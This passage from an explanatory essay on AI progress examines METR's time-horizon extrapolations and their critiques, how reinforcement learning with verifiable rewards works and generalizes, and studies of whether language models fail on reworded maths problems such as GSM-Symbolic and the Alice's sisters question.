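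METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment.

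### Extending the line

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long as a 40-hour working week. A model with a one-week horizon is therefore about 5.64 doublings away from a one-year horizon (2^5.64 ≈ 50). Those doublings take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and a little over 39 months if it doubles every seven.

The same arithmetic shows how much an error would matter:

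| Change to the calculation | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current horizon is 10 times too high | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time (b = 0.6) | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |

Forecasters in this camp are therefore not very worried about measurement errors, because even a tenfold error in the current horizon moves the date by only a year or two. The choice between the two doubling times matters about as much, and depends on whether the faster growth of recent years will last.

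The trend also implies how much success rates on individual tasks should rise. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If b stays at 0.6, next year's best model should succeed about 88% of the time on a task where this year's best model succeeds half the time. At seven months per doubling, the figure is about 74%.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's line to the same 2,000-hour year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, and calls the result an extrapolation, "not a forecast of product replacement". The range accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the tasks. The paper also fits a line to the earlier models alone and compares it with the later ones. This fairly tests whether extrapolation would have worked in the past but, as the paper notes, cannot show that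 the trend will continue.

### Objections to the measurements

The straight line assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It keeps the logistic curve but replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve fitted to the data, so difficulty can rise faster over some ranges of human time than others.

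They found that difficulty is almost flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. On all 12 measures they used, their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

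This weakens the trend less than one might expect. The estimates change most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch, and hardly at all for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each system's general ability on the tasks without converting the scores into hours, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its conversion into human time is inaccurate.

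Their warning about the future is more serious, because nobody has checked how difficulty changes beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours. Horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement if the difficulty curve flattens again, or stall while models continue to improve if it gets steeper. The calculation from 40 hours to 2,000 lies entirely in this unchecked range.

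In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis makes a broader objection to the scale. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Without one, Lewis argues, we cannot say whether AI is improving exponentially. For example, growth that looks exponential in hours is steady when measured in ability scores. But a forecast that models will complete year-long tasks by some date is about hours, so it doesn't need a universal unit of ability.

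The human timings are another source of error. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people and excludes those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

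If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is 2.3 times as long too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The trend then reaches a one-year horizon only 1.2 doublings earlier, or about four months at the recent rate.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. If METR tended to give the longest tasks to its most skilled people, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks. Recent models would then look less capable than they are, and the doubling time would look too long. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

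Results for the newest models also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, which slightly lowered the slope of the trend. However, a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the recent rate.

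The shape of the trend is harder to determine. METR found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity by a particular date. It rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is. Jonas Moss disagrees that the shape can be determined from the data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four reasonable models to the later data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but "disagree strongly about the future".

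METR's answer is a reasonable default for the next doubling or two. Moss's objection is stronger over five or six doublings, because curves that nearly coincide today have more time to diverge.

### From well-specified tasks to other work

All of these disputes are about longer tasks of one kind. The tasks behind METR's established trend are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR itself calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. In the example of the baker's rolls, the trend would cover increasingly long versions of the neatly stated problem, but not the version that nobody states neatly.

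Extending the trend to other framings therefore also requires assuming that ability in those framings is growing at a similar rate, even if it starts lower. If it is, ability in those framings lags by a roughly constant time. For example, if a model's horizon on ordinary office work is 32 times shorter than on METR's tasks, office work is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the recent rate. If growth in office work is slower, the gap keeps widening, and the date of a one-year horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to when AI could do a year of office work.

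METR defends the premise mainly by pointing to similar exponential trends it has found in other domains, though with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also did worse on the messier tasks in its own suite, but improved on them at a similar rate.

Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, doesn't accept the comparison between domains as independent support. In a reply published by Transformer, he says the other benchmarks share METR's weaknesses: many of their task lengths are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of these benchmarks. If so, the trends could agree because of shared errors.

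The time a task takes humans may not be the right measure of difficulty in some domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this time was only weakly related to models' success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little where long tasks are hardly more difficult than short ones. Progress in such domains may still be fast, but forecasters would need another way to measure it.

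Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the premise with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real-work horizons would trail benchmark horizons by about 18 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That would widen the gap, which the premise rules out.

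The comparison has weaknesses. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and instead converted their scores on another index into hours. Some of the tasks staff handed over may have been impossible, which would make an 80% success rate hard to reach at any task length. Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. Even so, the comparison is the right kind of evidence because it directly tests the rate of progress outside benchmarks.

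The rate of progress may depend on how easily a program can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have prioritized these fields, and automatic checks make them well suited to training with verifiable rewards. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks, in which case a doubling time of 3.6 months would be too optimistic for those tasks.

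## The view that ability grows mainly where training can check the answer

Epoch AI found its acceleration only in programming and mathematics. This fits a third view, that progress is real and fast but uneven because recent training favours problems whose answers a program can check. On this view, a record score on a coding benchmark and a blunder over an everyday question are both normal, and neither is much evidence about the other.

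In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. He argues that a forecaster then should have asked which jobs, such as bookkeeping, a programmer could specify as exact rules. For AI, he thinks the best question is whether a program can verify the result. If it can, a model can practise the task, provided it can also start afresh after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently. Models have to improve at other tasks through whatever carries over from that practice, or through weaker methods such as imitation.

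In the baker's shop, a program can check how many rolls are left, but there is no known correct answer for how many to bake tomorrow. Tomorrow's sales will give some evidence, but the baker gets only one attempt a day and can't repeat the day with a different number. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in fields where the right answer is ambiguous.

Mitchell would agree that success on a benchmark need not carry over to other work. But Karpathy's version also implies that the first tasks to improve will be those for which developers can build a checker.

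### How training with verifiable rewards works

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying someone else's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several verifiable rewards besides a passed unit test, including a valid proof and a score from a simulator.

One round of a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), goes like this:

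1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely, and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.
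5. The adjusted model attempts the next problems.

The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only 0.8% of its groups of eight, so this training works best on problems the model already solves some of the time.

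### What a model could learn from the reward

The reward depends on the answer, so the model can reach it in any way. If it rechecks its arithmetic in one attempt out of ten, and those attempts succeed more often than the rest, training will make rechecking more common. Rechecking helps in almost any subject, so the habit could be useful far from the training problems, as could the habit of abandoning an approach that isn't working. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy writes that models trained this way learn to break problems into steps and to go back and forth until they work something out.

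Training can only strengthen a habit that a model already shows in some of its attempts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, summarises experiments by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that lacked habits such as checking and backtracking improved less under the same training. More pre-training on text rich in such habits helped those models substantially. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a recipe that greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Meta's Llama models, which did not already correct their own mistakes.

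Some of the benefit does carry over to other subjects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after a small model trained only on GSM8K's school word problems, its average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and programming rose from 53.5% to between 53.9% and 56.6%, depending on which of five variants of the training method was used. The gains are modest, and a program can check the answers on all five tests, so the results don't show whether the model also got better at giving advice.

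The model may instead link its new skill to the conditions it was trained under. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which every question began with one of two strings of text. Rewarding the model on questions with one string drove its accuracy with the other string to zero, although the questions themselves were identical. The researchers had built the model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

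*MidTool* (2026) gives a less contrived example. Models with and without extra training on using software tools reached similar rewards during reinforcement learning, but the models with the extra training did clearly better on three outside tests, a difference the rewards alone didn't show.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The model Bhatia trained to solve the 15 puzzle shows how closely a skill can depend on the circumstances of practice. It learned by imitation, without rewards, but its whole training set is known. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each with a fixed algorithm, and trained a small model from scratch on the written solutions. He tested it on 3,000 new boards. It made exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996, solved two another way and failed on two.

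Then he gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the symbol that ends the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

This happened because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no starting board that easy. Yet every solution in the training set passes through a board one move from the end. The model had therefore seen the right final move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves, so a problem that started one move from the end was framed in a new way.

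Practice with rewards would not necessarily fix this. A program can easily check a solution to the 15 puzzle, but if the model practised on more random boards, nearly every attempt would succeed, so it would learn almost nothing. Someone would have to think to include easy boards. Even then, a model that makes the same wrong first move 97% of the time would try a different one in only about 22% of groups of eight attempts, so it would improve slowly at first.

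Karpathy made the same point about commercial models in a talk. Dubach quotes him in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever the companies put into the training mix.

### Shifts in task, length and format

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, applied the same idea to step-by-step reasoning. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch to transform short strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation was the shift-13 cipher, and the other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

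The models' full responses were correct 100% of the time on combinations of operations from the training data. When they had trained on three of the four possible two-step combinations and were tested on the fourth, the figure was 0.01%. In some tests they wrote the correct steps but gave a wrong answer. In others, they had to apply two operations in the reverse of the order they had practised. They wrote the steps in the practised order but still got every answer right, because those two operations give the same result in either order. Scoring only the answers would have missed these mistakes in the steps.

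Changes in length and format also reduced performance. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a stray token into the question reduced it more than deleting or replacing a token.

Zhao and colleagues support their findings with a theorem. In simplified form, it states:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a small term for sampling

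B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the test data differ from the training data, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If every test question uses an unseen combination, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is therefore consistent with the collapse but does not predict it, so the argument depends on the experiments.

The training set in those experiments was narrow, and training on combinations of only two operations does little to make a model learn how to combine operations in general. The models also needed little data to recover. They picked up a new combination quickly when unseen examples made up about 0.015% of further training. Developers can therefore fix a shift they foresee, but that doesn't help users who meet one that nobody foresaw.

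Zhao and colleagues trained their models on worked examples. Reinforcement learning, in which models practice and receive rewards, may lead to less copying. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares the two methods on new combinations of known parts and finds that models trained with reinforcement learning avoid copying the combinations that were frequent in training.

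### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 mathematics problems of a known type, then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar problem.

The model's gains carried over best to harder problems of the same type, though results varied by subject. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty the model had practised and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, practice on difficulty levels 1 to 4 did not improve accuracy at level 5, which stayed at 3%.

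Combining skills was harder. The researchers trained the model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. It often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but its accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by about 6 points or less. After practice with common divisors and with the roots of polynomials, it did no better than before on problems that involved both.

The last kind of problem needed a new method. In one family of training problems, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through cases. In the test, it must count the words of length *n* it can make from *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through cases is no longer feasible, but there is a short solution. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter break the limit,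 so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Accuracy on problems of this kind mostly stayed near zero.

In one case, practice raised the model's score by 56 points on ordinary problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows in a table of numbers), but lowered it by 30 points, from about 70%, on rank problems that called for a different approach. We would expect this if the reward strengthened a single tactic. But 1,000 problems from a few templates is very narrow practice, and commercial developers can mix many more types.

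### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

A model that improves at a task may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

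Here is an invented example with two problems and a base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and far worse with 128, because it has lost its rare successes on problem B.

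Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart, given 128 attempts each. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's working on the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

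They concluded that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did expand the range of problems it could solve. Greater reliability is still a large gain for ordinary users, because someone who can't check the answers can't use a model that is right once in 128 attempts.

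Several groups replied that the limit depends on how the training is done. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what models can solve. Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence that training helps most where the base model initially struggles, though their own results showed no such regular pattern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new abilities by combining smaller tasks they can already do. In work that Qu summarises, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pre-trained models and found gains even when the models had many attempts at a problem. The usual order, with worked examples before reinforcement learning, only made models succeed more often where they could already succeed.

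Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Then they varied the difficulty of the problems used for reinforcement learning.

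On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training improved the first attempt but never the score with 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised that score by up to 42%. The base model could occasionally solve problems of that length, so it sometimes got a reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing the model and move to harder problems as it improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a graded sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting limits.

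They also made a surface change, retelling the problems as stories in a new setting, such as ones about zoo animals or teachers in a school. Half of the practice problems used the new setting. When that setting made up none of the pre-training data, or only 0.1%, the model's skill did not carry over to it, even after the practice. When very simple examples in the new setting made up 1% of the data, the skill carried over even to problems of 20 operations.

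In November 2026, Qu tested how much a model needs to know beforehand. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so 48213 becomes 78213. Three small models learned to do each operation perfectly. They then practised sequences of two to four operations with rewards, some of them after seeing 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. This table gives their accuracy on new sequences before and after the practice:

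| Worked examples of sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 0% | 0% to 48% | 0% to 0% |
| 100 | 6% to 45% | 55% to 98% | 5% to 31% |
| 300 | 75% to 99% | 96% to 99% | 19% to 87% |

Without worked examples, two of the models never improved, although they knew both operations. Gemma did improve. According to its training logs, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before practice began, and these few successes were enough for it to start improving.

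Another group of models had encountered the second operation only inside sequences. After 300 worked examples and practice, they solved 17% to 40% of new sequences. Before the practice, though, they had almost always failed when Qu tested them on that operation by itself. A test of that operation alone would have missed an ability they had in another framing.

According to these results, reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills, but only after the base model has found a few complete solutions by chance.

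### From small models to large ones

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and most used artificial tasks. The leading models learn from far more varied data, which could change the result. A model that has seen thousands of operations in many combinations is more likely to learn a general way of combining them. It will also happen to solve more problems correctly during training, so rewards can reinforce more correct solutions. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to explain if this training can add only a little.

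Zhao and colleagues tried to answer this objection. They found the same pattern in models of every size they trained from scratch, and similar trends when they trained existing models with 8 and 14 billion weights further on their letter puzzles. So broad pre-training alone did not prevent the effects of narrow training afterward. It remains unclear whether broader training afterward would, because the further training was as narrow as before.

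The thresholds are also hard to apply to larger training sets. In the experiment with new settings, 1% of pre-training was roughly 100 million tokens, which would be less than 0.002% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's. If the amount of text matters, large models have probably seen enough of nearly every ordinary setting, but if the share matters, most specialised subjects fall short. The experiment can't settle this, because it used only one size of training set.

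Supporters of this view, like those of pattern completion, could explain any result afterwards by guessing what was in the training data. Karpathy's criterion is easier to test because it concerns the task, and anyone can judge in advance whether a program could score a task quickly and cheaply. If models improved just as fast on tasks that a program could not score this way, the view would be wrong.

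## Do models fail when only the wording or numbers change?

A surface change, such as turning the baker's rolls into the florist's tulips, is the mildest change in framing. A model may solve the first problem and fail the second. Before concluding from this that it was never reasoning, we need to know that the new version is no harder than the old one and that the drop in score is too large to be chance. Some of the best-known studies don't meet one of these conditions, but at least one striking result meets both.

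### One hundred problems, fifty versions each

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, then ran 25 models on them. Most were open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the rest were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and a preview of o1.

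Most of the models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B lost almost nothing. New names alone had little effect on the average score, while new numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models were incapable of "genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated the steps of similar solutions they had seen, but a leak alone could explain the drop.

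The researchers also pointed to the spread in scores across the 50 tests. The gap between the best and worst scores was over 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers thought a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread therefore shows little more than that the models make mistakes, and that the mistakes aren't always on the same templates.

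In another experiment, the researchers made problems longer. For example, they took a question about the price of a phone call and added a further price cut after 25 minutes, then a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition. People would find the longer problems harder too, so this result is little evidence that models fail when only the wording or numbers change.

### Twenty of the models, tested again

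The study reached a very large audience, and *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a tutorial on statistics for testing language models, used it as an example of an analysis with gaps. In the fullest re-examination, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models on the 100 original questions and their 5,000 variants.

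Variants of one problem are not independent, and these 5,000 come from only 100 templates, some much harder than others, each with a single original for comparison. Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect of interest from differences between the items. They wrote it as:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" records whether the language model got a question right. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. "(1|Id)" gives each template its own difficulty. The method estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change, on average, from the original to a new version of the same template. For example, an odds ratio of 0.5 would lower the odds from 4 to 1 (80% correct) to 2 to 1 (67%).

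To see how much chance could affect the estimate, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the odds ratio. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If the effect was on the same side of zero in nearly all 2,000 recalculations, it probably did not depend on which templates happened to be in the test.

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop. After a correction for testing 20 models, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

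The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 77.0% to 69.9%. This drop was not significant, but the uncertainty range for the change in its odds of answering correctly ran from a fall of nearly four fifths to a slight rise. One hundred originals are too few to measure a drop of this size well. The 19 falls are also not independent evidence, because all the models answered the same originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

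The original problems did have easier numbers. Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

To measure how much the size of the numbers mattered, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The baker's problem, with 3 trays, 14 rolls and 20 sold, scores 0.48 + 1.15 + 1.30 = 2.9. With 47 trays of 386 rolls, it scores 5.6. When they included this measure in the mixed model, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. So some of the errors that looked like faulty reasoning were probably arithmetic mistakes.

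The researchers then changed the instructions. Like the original study, they had put eight solved examples before each question. They now rewrote the solutions in four ways: in plainer words, in words under fixed headings, as a short computer program, and as a program with fixed sections. A separate program ran the code, so in those two formats the language model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of the four new formats. The table gives accuracy on the originals and then on the variants for four of the models:

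| Model | Original format | Words under headings | Program with sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% to 39.7% | 63.0% to 46.0% | 66.0% to 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% to 61.1% | 72.0% to 71.2% | 68.0% to 67.9% |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% to 75.1% | 78.0% to 77.7% | 78.0% to 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% to 47.4% | 16.0% to 13.2% | 49.0% to 49.9% |

Phi-2 lost 20 points in the original format, but almost nothing when it could have a program do the arithmetic, so it could evidently set up most of the new problems just as well as the old ones. Larger numbers had little or no effect on Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these models' results except patterns learned from the training data.

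A drop in accuracy can disappear because a model does badly on the original problems too. With the headings, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the originals fell to 16%, and it often gave no answer at all, so its accuracy had little room to fall further on the altered versions. The researchers also retested only the models with significant drops. Some of those drops were probably large partly by chance and would have shrunk on any second test.

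Repeating the experiment did not always give the same numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, but Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3 points when they repeated the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not record the exact model versions, which may explain some of the difference.

The re-evaluation shows that the evidence for a general failure was weak, at least for these small models. It did not include OpenAI's models, any recent models, or the questions with an irrelevant clause, where Mirzadeh and colleagues had found by far their largest drops.

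### The same number, written differently

One way to avoid the problem of larger numbers is to keep every value and change only how it is written. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made 677 pairs of GSM8K questions. In about half, they replaced the characters' names. In the rest, they rewrote expressions such as "$5" as "5 dollars". They tested three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights and counted how often a model got the original right and the new version wrong:

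| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures leave out the pairs that went from wrong to right, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model gets half the questions right in each version, and its mistakes in one are independent of its mistakes in the other. A quarter of the pairs will go from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right, so the score won't change. The results for names could come mostly from this kind of instability, which would fit the small effect that Mirzadeh and colleagues found.

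Instability cannot explain Mistral's result with the new number format. If 63.1% of pairs went from right to wrong, at most 36.9% went from wrong to right, so accuracy must have fallen by at least 26 points. That is a large drop for a change that no adult would notice, though this Mistral model is small and fairly old.

Han and colleagues also looked for the source of the mistakes. For 60 failures in each model, they copied the internal values from the run on the original question into the run on the altered one, one network layer at a time. In Llama, this restored the right answer in 43 cases, so its mistakes often depended on a few layers. It worked in only three cases for Mistral and none for Qwen. Models of similar size can therefore fail on the same change for different internal reasons, which makes it risky to generalize from one model to language models as a whole.

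### A clause that should not matter

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini, a small reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across all such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%. Most models did no better when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, beforehand.

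Chance doesn't explain this result, so the dispute is over whether the added clause is really irrelevant. One objection is that people usually mention a detail because it matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, tested this objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it rejected a remark that a reviewer had later changed three of a basketball player's shots from three-pointers to two-pointers, but kept a mention of a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the question.

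With all the clauses, the drop was close to the one in the original study. With only the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. This test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out, so better training since then cannot explain its improvement, and ambiguity is the more likely explanation.

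The filtering could have removed difficult clauses along with unfair ones, because a clause that one language model readily identifies as irrelevant may also be easy for others to ignore. This is less of a worry because a second, less strict judge kept 36% of the clauses, again with no clear drop in accuracy. But both judges were language models, and people would be a better standard. Most people, for example, would probably count a small kiwi as a kiwi, so ambiguity does less to excuse a wrong answer in that problem than in the one about the basketball player.

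### Alice's sisters

The strongest evidence against the models comes from a much simpler problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked, "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and four sisters, each brother has five sisters.

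The test used four choices of N and M, with no value larger than 7, and GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was right almost every time with one choice of numbers and wrong almost every time with another. Its accuracy varied in the same way whether the instructions told it to think carefully or to give only the final number.

These results meet both conditions. No choice of small numbers makes the problem noticeably harder, and chance could hardly take a success rate from near 1 to near 0 over 60 attempts. Nezhurina and colleagues also ruled out simpler causes by keeping the first sentence and changing the question:

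| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

The models did well on all of these questions, including the last, which has the same answer as the original, and the large swings mostly disappeared. GPT-4 could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice among the girls, but it could not reliably combine these steps to work out how many sisters her brother has.

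This looks like what McCoy and colleagues would expect from a system that weighs likely answers, although the study does not show why some numbers worked better than others. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 never reasoned. When its answer was right, its working was usually right too. In weaker models, some correct answers came from completely wrong working, and the researchers did not count these.

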